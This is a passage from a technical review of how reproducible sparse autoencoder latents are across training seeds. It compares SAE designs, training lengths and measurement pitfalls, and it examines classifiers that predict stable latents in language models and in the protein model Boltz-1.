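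Judging by the JumpReLU rows, the trade-off seems at least partly avoidable. With 93 active latents, JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

The share of unstable latents depends on the layer and model as much as on the SAE's design. In GPT-2, 22 per cent of TopK latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3 per cent at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, at most 4 per cent were unstable at any of the three layers tested. These figures are for dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and the share can change greatly with dictionary size. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it was 6 per cent at this size and 47 per cent at four times the size.

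### Why studies disagree about TopK and L1

The table matches the finding by Paulo and Belrose that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Of the seven SAE designs they trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, with TopK at about 0.80.

Dead and rarely active latents probably explain much of the conflict. Song and colleagues broke their scores down by firing frequency and found that many latents in their ReLU SAE rarely fired and added almost nothing to its PW-MCC. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose, in a discussion of their paper, similarly suggested that studies differ in how many latents are dead. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues fit this explanation. Only 0.3 per cent of latents in their sparser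 ReLU SAE were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead, and the L1 penalty had a large advantage in that setting.

The studies also chose their settings differently. Song and colleagues searched over settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so they compared designs at their most repeatable. Paulo and Belrose compared designs at equal sparsity. Both choices are valid, but the same designs can rank differently under each.

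Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. Suppose that an SAE uses exactly k latents on each input, reconstructs every input perfectly, and never represents two different combinations of k latents by the same vector. If the data are also rich enough, the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scaling of its latents, so every seed must find it. The theorem guarantees uniqueness from a suitable set of k × C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of F. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents and k = 3, and far more than any possible dataset could contain for 16,384 latents and k = 64. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a simulation with 16 known directions and only 50,000 examples, TopK recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. But the researchers gave the TopK SAE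 the true value of k, which nobody knows for a language model. They present their results on real activations as empirical evidence only.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK might be worse because it is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in two scores can swap which latent is active. SAE training has many local optima, and the discontinuity may add more places for training to get stuck, though they did not test this explanation.

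On balance, the evidence favours L1 for repeatability, as long as few of its latents are dead. L1's usual drawback, worse reconstruction, doesn't fully explain the difference. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same variance (85.6 and 86.2 per cent), yet 76 per cent of the ReLU latents are stable, compared with only 62 per cent of the TopK ones. However, the ReLU SAE needs nearly three times as many active latents to explain that much variance.

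### How training length changes the result

Training on more data makes latents more repeatable, but repeatability takes far longer to achieve than good reconstruction. In Liu's small transformer, the reconstruction loss levelled off by the twentieth pass through the data, while the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than a thousand passes. An SAE whose loss has stopped improving may therefore still be far from its final dictionary.

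Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length of their main TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then flattened out at about 8 per cent. It was already 9.8 per cent at a billion tokens, so training on ten times as much data lowered it by less than two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but more slowly over time. Longer training thus makes some intermediate latents stable, but other latents still depend on the seed.

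Ghosh and colleagues found the same gap between reconstruction and repeatability when they reduced the training data. On Gemma 2 2B, replacing activations with a BatchTopK SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well after 5 million tokens as after 500 million. On a scale where 1 means no loss at all, the average difference was 0.007. Yet only 2 per cent of latents in the 5-million-token SAE passed the strict matching rule. The threshold matters a great deal here, as shown by their BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B, each compared with a 500-million-token SAE:

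| Training tokens | Both similarities at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 25 million | 66% | 36% | 9% |
| 50 million | 73% | 49% | 18% |

Most latents in the SAE trained on 50 million tokens were already near a latent of the reference SAE, but few closely matched one. A short training run is therefore a poor way to save money on a stability test, because it makes latents that have not finished training look seed-dependent.

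### A control with a random GPT-2

Heap and colleagues had shown that latents from a random network can have convincing descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether such latents also recur across training runs. They trained SAEs with several seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and settings as for the trained GPT-2. Across a wide range of thresholds, the trained model had a large group of stable latents. In the random model, that group was far smaller, and most latents were unstable. Descriptions of the random model's latents still predicted their activity well, so an interpretation score alone would not have revealed that the network was random.

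This is the best evidence that recurrence measures something that interpretation scores do not. If the SAE procedure produced stable latents regardless of its input, the random model would have had them too.

The result is a little surprising, because a random network passes on the words of its input, so a detector for a common word could recur in every run. Such detectors may fail to recur because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary has only 16,384 latents. Each run would have to group the tokens somehow, and with random weights no grouping is much better than another. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also used a single architecture, so it is unclear whether a larger dictionary on a random network would look more stable.

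### Activations that share a large average

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. If all activations share a large component, otherwise unrelated vectors will point in roughly the same direction.

Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part of length m and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts perpendicular to each other. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of m²/(m² + 1). This is 0.36 when m = 0.75 and reaches 0.7 when m is a little above 1.5. If 0.7 counts as a match, every vector would then match every other.

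Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect in layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They grouped the activations into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres. After they subtracted the mean activation, it fell to 0.002. For DINOv2, an image model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

These figures are for cluster centres, not for the latents of a trained SAE. An SAE can store the average activation in its decoder bias, which leaves the decoder directions free to represent what varies. The error is therefore most serious for methods that keep latents close to the data points, and it may have inflated the results above by much less than 0.36. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, normalised their activations by the mean and standard deviation before training. A researcher can easily check for the problem by computing the average similarity between randomly chosen latents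 from the two runs, which should be close to zero.

### Dead latents in the denominator

Dead latents stay close to their random starting directions, so they have no match in a second run with different starting weights. Including them can therefore greatly lower the share of latents that recur. If 60 per cent of a dictionary is dead and 80 per cent of the live latents recur, the share for the whole dictionary is 32 per cent. A dead share of 60 per cent is realistic, since Simon and colleagues put the figure at 50 to 95 per cent for many networks, especially in biology and vision.

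If the two runs start from the same weights, dead latents make the measured share of reappearing latents too high instead of too low. They match perfectly because neither run has changed their weights, and the share in the same example rises to 92 per cent.

One remedy is to report the stable share both for all latents and for those that fire often enough to judge, as Lim and colleagues do. Dead latents can't fully explain their result at k = 256, because 21 per cent of the latents in that dictionary fired often enough. If all of these had recurred, the stable share of all latents would have been at least 21 per cent, but it was almost zero.

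The definition of a "live" latent also needs checking. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder row and its decoder direction exceeds 0.1. This works when the training penalty shrinks unused weights to zero, as it can in that study. In an ordinary SAE, the decoder often starts as a copy of the encoder, so a latent whose weights have never changed could have a similarity of 1 and be counted as alive. It is safer to count how often each latent fires on held-out text.

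### What differs between two runs

"Another seed" can mean new starting weights, a new order of the training data, or both. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, keeping the data and its order fixed. Brzozowski and Chung inspected Song and colleagues' code and found that it does the same. None of these figures measures how many latents would recur if another team trained an SAE on a fresh sample of text, and the share would probably be lower.

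Some comparisons use SAEs that had the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so latents that match between layers of that collection may be similar partly because of the shared start. The data study by Ghosh and colleagues probably has the same limitation. In two of its three examples of matched latents, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were different. If so, the study's percentages measure only the effect of more data, and the overlap could be even lower with new starting weights. Much of the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which build their latents from cluster centres, has also come from a shared starting point.

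Brzozowski and Chung recommend measuring the distance between two runs throughout training. In their test of ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the runs started far apart, and the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart in the other run (one minus the cosine similarity) fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Since the two runs had nothing in common at the start, training on the data must have made them more similar. If the distance is already zero before the first training step, agreement at the end is not evidence that the data produced it.

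## What recurring and non-recurring latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable latents in one TopK SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2, whose latents they had checked against 95 other runs. Unstable latents mostly respond to how words are spelled, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and meanings.

### Fragments and phrases

On average, stable latents fire on 0.44 per cent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, and more of the stable latents reach high activations. Token entropy separates the groups less well, because each group has both a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy one. The clusters differ in what they respond to. Unstable latents range from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments, and stable ones range from single words and close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express. Two of these latents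 resemble the earlier invented pair, which had equal entropy and responded to "wr" words and words about grief. An unstable latent responds to "wr" at the start of words, and a stable one responds to words for peace and calm.

To measure this difference, the researchers had Qwen3-32B describe the latents, kept the descriptions that scored above 0.7 and counted certain words in them:

| Word in the description | Recurs in under 5% of runs (1,020 latents) | 5–10% (220) | 90–95% (1,053) | At least 95% (6,547) |
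|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

The gaps between the first and last columns are far larger than the sampling error, which is at most three percentage points. Much of the change is between the first two columns, so even latents that recur in 5 to 10 per cent of runs look noticeably different from those that almost never recur.

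The descriptions of stable and unstable latents still overlap, and the stable group is much larger. "Substring" appears in the descriptions of about 740 stable latents and about 400 unstable ones. Discarding every latent with this word in its description would therefore remove more stable latents than unstable ones.

Descriptions of stable latents also predict activity better. Perfect detection scores are about 4.5 times as common for stable latents as for unstable ones. That ratio exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because a perfect score requires all 14 answers to be correct. A judge with 90 per cent accuracy gets all 14 right 23 per cent of the time, and one with 81 per cent accuracy does so 5 per cent of the time. A gap of nine percentage points in accuracy would therefore be enough to make perfect scores more than four times as common.

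In another test, GPT-5 received 50 descriptions from each group, labelled 0 or 1 without an explanation of the labels, and then labelled 100 new ones. It was right 88 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 80 to 93 per cent). On a balanced set, calling a latent unstable whenever its description contains "substring" would be right only about 64 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 must have used other differences too.

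This accuracy would not carry over to a whole dictionary, because the test used equal numbers of stable and unstable latents and left out those in between. If a classifier correctly labelled 88 per cent of each group in a set of 6,547 stable and 1,020 unstable latents, almost half of the latents it labelled unstable would be stable.

Non-recurring latents can also have specific and accurate descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87 over 200 sequences. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. They chose this pair for its contrast, but across the dictionary many latents that appeared in only one of nine runs had high scores. Some fired more often than latents found in all nine. Comparing whole dictionaries,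 Ghosh and colleagues also found that more training data made latents more repeatable but did not consistently raise their interpretation scores.

Gerasimov and colleagues did not control for firing frequency when they compared descriptions, so fragments may be common among unstable latents partly because each fragment is rare. A simulation by Song and colleagues suggests how rarity could cause instability. They trained a TopK SAE with 80 latents on artificial data containing 800 concepts in ten clusters. The number of latents for a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a cluster that was twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. Concepts in the rare clusters had to share very few latents, and the SAE recovered them poorly.

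There are many word beginnings such as "Tor", "Tro" and "wr", and each is rare, so different runs could easily group them differently. The description of one unstable latent in GPT-2 listed "wa", "por" and "po" together, which looks like an arbitrary grouping that another run would probably not repeat.

### What happens when someone switches them off

To compare the groups' effects, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones, repeating each draw ten times. The other latents kept their activations, so they could not compensate for the missing ones. They measured explained variance, then put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

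Removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance and only modestly worsened the predictions. Removing a quarter as many stable latents harmed both much more. Unstable latents fire less often, but the four-to-one ratio more than compensates for this. At the average frequencies, four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, yet they have less effect.

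The unstable group is also a small part of each reconstruction. Judging from its size and average frequency, about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable, while more than 30 are stable. Stable latents are much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in an SAE trained on the next layer.

An average over random draws can hide a few unstable latents with large effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in seven of ten models, the 50 latents with the greatest effect recurred less often than latents in the dictionary as a whole, although 87 per cent of them recurred in Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 result therefore describes typical unstable latents and does not show that any particular one is unimportant.

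### Different directions in the same space

If a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, training only weakly constrains its direction. Unstable latents could then be noise or different ways of dividing up the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by examining where the decoder directions lie.

A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions had an F1 score of about 0.7, and it did almost as well on SAEs trained from other seeds. If a tenth of latents are unstable, calling every latent unstable would score only 0.18. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in a recognisable part of the activation space, and this part is similar in every run.

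The r perpendicular directions that best captured one run's unstable latents accounted for nearly the same share of squared length in another run's unstable latents as in the first run's. The space that the unstable latents span therefore recurred, even though the individual latents did not.

This space is smaller than the one that stable latents span, but not small. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions fills and, like the effective number of tokens, is the exponential of an entropy. By this measure, in samples of equal size, unstable latents filled about 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and stable ones about 81 per cent. Two spaces of roughly 500 dimensions must overlap within 768, so the classifier's success in other runs is better evidence of a shared region than overlap alone.

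A two-dimensional example shows how two runs can agree on a space but not on any latent in it. Suppose that a model represents the months as 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on. Three latents are enough to reach every point, since SAE activations cannot be negative and two latents can only reach the points between them. SAE A learns directions for January, May and September, and SAE B learns directions for March, July and November. With the best possible activations, both reconstruct every month exactly:

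| Month | Active latents in SAE A | Active latents in SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| January | January 1 | November 1, March 1 |
| February | January 1.15, May 0.58 | March 1.15, November 0.58 |
| March | January 1, May 1 | March 1 |
| July | May 1, September 1 | July 1 |

The closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and no latent passes a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets of directions span the same plane. A language model could accurately describe A's January latent, perhaps as "winter months", but no latent in SAE B would fit that description.

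The two SAEs are equally good only because the months are equally common. If texts mentioned January, May and September more often, an L1 penalty would favour SAE A, whose activations for those months add up to 1 instead of 2. TopK training with room for two active latents would favour neither. This may be one reason why L1 training gives more repeatable latents. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that the starting weights and regularisation should affect whether runs agree on single directions within a shared subspace, but matter less for whether they agree on the subspace.

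Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight of the 100. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general directions almost perfectly, and the latents for them recurred in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned in different runs were more similar than expected by chance. The pattern was the same for other plane sizes and sparsity levels.

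The simulation is messier than the example with the months. Twenty latents spread around a plane would be 18 degrees apart on average, so almost any direction in the plane would be well within 46 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. If the latents differed between runs only in their position within the plane, nearly all of them would recur. But their reappearance probability was low, which suggests that many also pointed partly out of the plane.

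The researchers could still partly recover the true directions. They took data points where exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the unstable latents had been. But this method requires knowing the true number of directions, which is unknown for a language model, and retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve explained variance. The researchers conclude that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but they do not conclude that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

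### Concepts that lie along a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should expect autoencoders trained from different seeds to learn different latents whenever a concept has more than one dimension. The paper found that in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week, years, colours and temperatures lie along curved shapes called manifolds. Moving an activation along a manifold, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold.

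An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of latents that span the space containing it, so that every point uses the same group. It can also use a separate latent for each stretch of the curve, such as one for each day. Many sets of directions span the same space, and a curve can be divided in many places, so different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid sets of latents.

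All five SAE designs tested mixed the two solutions. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active on every year with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. In a simulation with 48 known shapes, the number of active latents determined which solution appeared. With about four active at a time, compact groups of latents spanned the shapes. With more active, many latents were redundant.

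These experiments show that SAEs divide curved concepts among many latents. They do not compare how different seeds divide the same curve, so the link to instability is a plausible inference. It fits latents that respond to meanings, such as years and colours, better than those that respond to spelling, which are most of the unstable latents in GPT-2. It would also cover spelling latents if the model stored many word fragments in a few shared dimensions, but nobody has shown this.

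If the argument is right, someone who finds an unstable latent should look for the group it belongs to. Comparing decoder directions is a poor way to find the group, because latents for distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues got better results from a statistical model of which latents are active together and which exclude each other. The model put latents for colours, days and temperatures in separate groups, and found another group related to measurement error in scientific texts. They regard it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

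### Whether matched latents mean the same

When two latents match, a description of one should also fit the other. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the descriptions of the closest matches averaged 8.3 out of 10 for similarity. GPT-4.1 wrote each description from the latent's ten strongest examples in 100,000 texts and also rated the pairs.

Descriptions can also agree when the decoder directions match less closely. In one pair with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58, both latents responded to "yellow", and GPT-4.1 rated the agreement between their descriptions 9 out of 10. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, the first latent would count as missing from the second run, although that run also has a latent for "yellow".

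The ratings do not control for firing frequency, which rises with cosine similarity. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. The describing model has fewer good examples of a rare latent, so its descriptions of two rare latents might disagree even if the latents meant the same thing. Comparing pairs within one frequency band would remove most of this problem. Having GPT-4.1 describe the same latent twice, from different examples, would show what rating to expect for a perfect match. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether the 8.3 rating reflects small differences in meaning or only in wording.

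Another way to compare two latents is to remove each one and see whether the model's output changes in the same way. Li (2026) did this for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two output changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of one-to-one pairs passed. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, 59, 79 and 89 per cent passed. No weaker match passed, nor did any pair after Li shuffled the matches.

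A short calculation explains why a similarity of 0.7 is not enough. Let c be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference between their contributions at the SAE's layer is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². Two latents with c = 0.7 that are active on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions (ρ = 1) therefore have an error of at least 0.51, about twice Li's limit of 0.25. Meeting that limit requires cρ to be at least 0.87. This error can be calculated without running the later layers, and it correctly predicted whether a pair would pass in about 99 per cent of cases.

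Li also tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs passed this test. Such failures can occur even when the two SAEs share a subspace. In the months example, SAE B spans the same plane as SAE A, but the best fixed weighting of B's three latents still misses about two-thirds of the squared contribution of A's January latent over the year. In March, only B's March latent is active, and no weight can turn its direction towards January. An edit that switches off an unstable latent may therefore have no equivalent in another SAE, even if both SAEs contain the same information.

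The percentages may be quite different for language models. Li's SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, and in one setting an average of 552 latents were active at once. Li also wanted to know whether latents that passed kept their meaning in the other run, but the images had labels for too few of the relevant objects to tell.

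## Choosing latents without training many dictionaries

Testing latents for recurrence takes extra training runs, and testing them for meaning takes many calls to a language model, so a way to choose which latents to test using little compute would be very useful. Lim and colleagues looked for statistics of a single SAE that predict which of its latents will recur. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook tested whether recurrence predicts which latents are interpretable, and found that a simpler statistic predicted this at least as well.

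### Six statistics from one run

Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m for each of three values of k, changing only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if both of the other runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if neither did. They left out latents with a match in only one run, and those below their floor of 100 firings. For each remaining latent, they computed six statistics from its own SAE:

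- **Activation frequency**, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Mean activation** on the tokens where the latent fires, also on a logarithmic scale.
- **Neighbour crowding**, the mean cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the ten most similar directions in the same dictionary.
- **Reconstruction contribution**, the average rise in squared error when the latent is set to zero on a token where it fires.
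- **Encoder norm**, the length of the latent's encoder row.
- **Encoder bias**, the constant added to the latent's score.

If five of a latent's ten nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.5 and the other five have a similarity of 0.3, its crowding is 0.4. 8,192 random directions in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions would have a crowding of about 0.15.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which weights each statistic and adds up the results. At k = 64, its AUC was 0.869, meaning that a random stable latent outscored a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time. Frequency alone had an AUC of 0.610. It was the obvious baseline because Song and colleagues had found that frequent latents recur more. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

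| Statistic | AUC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Reconstruction contribution works well alone but adds almost nothing to the others, probably because it is nearly the same measure as mean activation. Let e be the SAE's error on a token, d the latent's decoder direction and z its activation. Setting the latent to zero changes the squared error from ‖e‖² to ‖e + zd‖², a rise of z² + 2z(e·d). If the error is roughly perpendicular to d, the rise is about z². The formula also gives the rise without rerunning the decoder for each latent.

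An AUC of 0.869 is high enough for ranking latents but too low for discarding them. If the scores of stable and unstable latents followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff with the same error rate for both groups would classify about 79 per cent of each correctly. Since 76 per cent of the labelled latents were stable, 92 per cent of those above the cutoff would be stable, but so would 46 per cent of those below it. Real performance would be somewhat worse, because the researchers left out the latents with a match in only one run, which are the hardest to classify.

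The AUC was almost as high at k = 128 (0.863) but only 0.708 at k = 256, where about 16 per cent of the latents above the firing floor were stable.

### Using the classifier on another model

Someone has to train several SAEs to get the labels for such a classifier, so it saves money only if it also works on models without labels. The earlier classifier of Gerasimov and colleagues reads the decoder direction itself, which ties it to models with activations of the same length. The six statistics exist for any SAE of this design, whatever the size of the model. Lim and colleagues fitted their classifier on Pythia-70m and tested it on three other models at k = 64:

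| Model | Training tokens | AUC with Pythia-70m's scaling | AUC with the new model's scaling | AUC when fitted on the new model's labels | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 1 billion | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410m | 500 million | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

Scaling means subtracting a statistic's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all six statistics are in comparable units. Within the Pythia family, it made no difference which model the averages came from. On GPT-2, the original scaling gave a result worse than chance. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so an ordinary difference between two GPT-2 latents on this statistic outweighed the other five. Recomputing the averages and standard deviations on GPT-2, which requires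 no labels, fixed most of the problem.

Part of the difference in scale probably comes from the first token of each text, whose activation norm is 34 times the median in GPT-2 and 9 times the median in Pythia-70m. The researchers kept this token and did not test the effect of dropping it. Using the logarithm of reconstruction contribution might also help, because multiplying every value by the same factor would then add the same constant to every latent's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

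The classifier transferred much worse between training lengths. A classifier fitted on SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion, and rescaling lowered this to 0.630. Only 15 per cent of the labelled latents were stable at 50 million tokens, so the classifier had learned to separate groups very different from those at a billion. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that latents keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off. The labels should therefore come from SAEs trained for about as long as the new one.

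Someone with no labels can still rank latents by crowding, which had the highest AUC of any single statistic on GPT-2 (0.698). But neither crowding nor the classifier shows what share of a new dictionary is stable, so choosing a cutoff still takes a second run.

### Why crowded latents recur

Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones, because every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas runs could divide up a crowded region in different ways.

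Theory gives some reason to expect that latents with close neighbours are less likely to recur. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) explains that a vector has a unique sparse description only under conditions such as low similarity between the dictionary's directions. If an SAE activates the wrong one of two latents at strength 1, the squared error is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. This is 2 for perpendicular directions but only 0.2 when c is 0.9, so training does little to discourage the mistake when the directions are similar. These conditions guarantee a unique description when they hold, but latents with close neighbours may still recur when they don't. Near-duplicates were also rare in these SAEs, so most latents with close neighbours were probably much easier to tell apart from them than two latents with a similarity of 0.9.

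Crowding and stability both depend on cosine similarities between decoder directions, so the link between them could be an artefact. A latent in a dense region might have a match in another run only because many directions point that way. The researchers tested this by randomly rotating the other run's dictionary, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first run. After the rotation, no latent had a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. They then labelled the best-matching latents as stable, in the same proportion as before the rotation, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.

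They also checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The typical correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. It was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. This is strong evidence that crowded latents aren't just matching arbitrary directions in a subspace that both runs share.

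Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, and that every run devotes many latents to them. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the SAE gave common groups of concepts more latents and recovered them better. A latent's own frequency can't be the whole explanation, because adding it to crowding raised the AUC only from 0.816 to 0.818. But a rare latent can still belong to a common group, as when a latent for an unusual legal phrase sits among many latents for legal text.

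Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that training has changed isolated latents the least. A random direction has no close neighbours, so a latent still near its random start would look isolated and also fail to recur. The classifier did best (0.937) on SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens, when many latents were probably still near their random starts. Following the same latents through training would show whether they gain close neighbours before they become stable.

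Crowding is a comparison within one dictionary, and a more crowded dictionary is not necessarily more stable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that penalising large weights made more latents recur on the same layer of Pythia-70m, although at k = 80 and above the surviving directions were less similar to one another.

Dead latents can also distort the crowding measure. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined latents with a nearest-neighbour cosine similarity above 0.97 in one large SAE, and found that all of those neighbours were dead. Leaving dead latents out of the list of neighbours avoids this distortion.

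### Choosing which latents a judge sees

Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, serves as a token, and the usual vocabulary has only 20 entries. The main part of the network, the trunk, computes a vector for each residue, and a second part turns these vectors into atomic positions. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Boltz-1 with three seeds and 2,048 latents per SAE.

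Jedryszek and Crook sampled latents that activate infrequently from layer 20 of the trunk and kept 141 after screening for density. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took the intruder test on each latent, with protein fragments instead of text passages. A latent passed if Claude was right at least half the time, which is a stricter standard than beating chance. Of the 141 latents, 17 passed.

For each latent, the researchers also averaged the cosine similarities to its one-to-one matches in the other two SAEs. They called a latent stable if the average was at least 0.5. This rule is looser than requiring 0.7 in every run, since similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 would be enough. By this rule, 17 latents were stable, and 9 of them passed the intruder test.

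The judge passed 17 of the 141 latents it evaluated (12 per cent), or one for every 8.3 evaluations. If it had evaluated only the 17 stable latents, it would have passed 9 of them (53 per cent), or one for every 1.9 evaluations. Evaluating only stable latents would therefore have reduced the number of evaluations per passing latent by a factor of 4.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5). But it would have missed 8 of the 17 passing latents, for a recall of 53 per cent.

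The alternative is residue precision, the share of a latent's firings that fall on the amino acid it fires on most often. A latent counts as firing when its activation is at least 60 per cent of its maximum. If a latent fires on 100 residues and 70 of them are lysine, its residue precision is 0.70. Like token entropy, residue precision measures how concentrated the firings are, and it needs only one SAE.

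| Latents sent to the judge | Number | Passed | Hit rate | Recall | Evaluations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 12% | 100% | 8.3 |
| Stability at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 53% | 53% | 1.9 |
| Residue precision at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 56% | 82% | 1.8 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 90% | 53% | 1.1 |

All nine stable latents that passed also had high residue precision, and the seven stable latents with low residue precision all failed. In this sample, selecting latents by residue precision alone would therefore have included every stable latent that passed.

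Stability is also a less attractive filter once the cost of training is included. Judging all 141 latents cost $28.76, probably less than training two more SAEs would. For the whole dictionary, the researchers estimate that judging would cost $420 without the stability filter and $43 with it. At that scale, the savings could cover the extra training runs, but the filter would miss many interpretable latents.

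### What the judge rewards

Residue precision may do well mainly because it measures the same information the judge uses. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picks the intruder using only the amino acids highlighted in each fragment. The rule was right in 36 per cent of 5,640 trials, compared with 34 per cent for the judge. Of the 17 latents that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

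In 150 trials, the intruder and the other fragments had the same most common highlighted amino acid. The judge was right in only 15 per cent of these, which is no better than guessing. The prompt may have contributed to this weakness by directing the judge to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid.

The 14 out of 17 result is therefore not independent evidence that residue precision finds meaningful latents. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of the measure only after seeing what the judge rewarded in this same sample. A fairer test would use new latents and match every intruder's highlighted amino acids to those of the other fragments, so that only the context could distinguish it.

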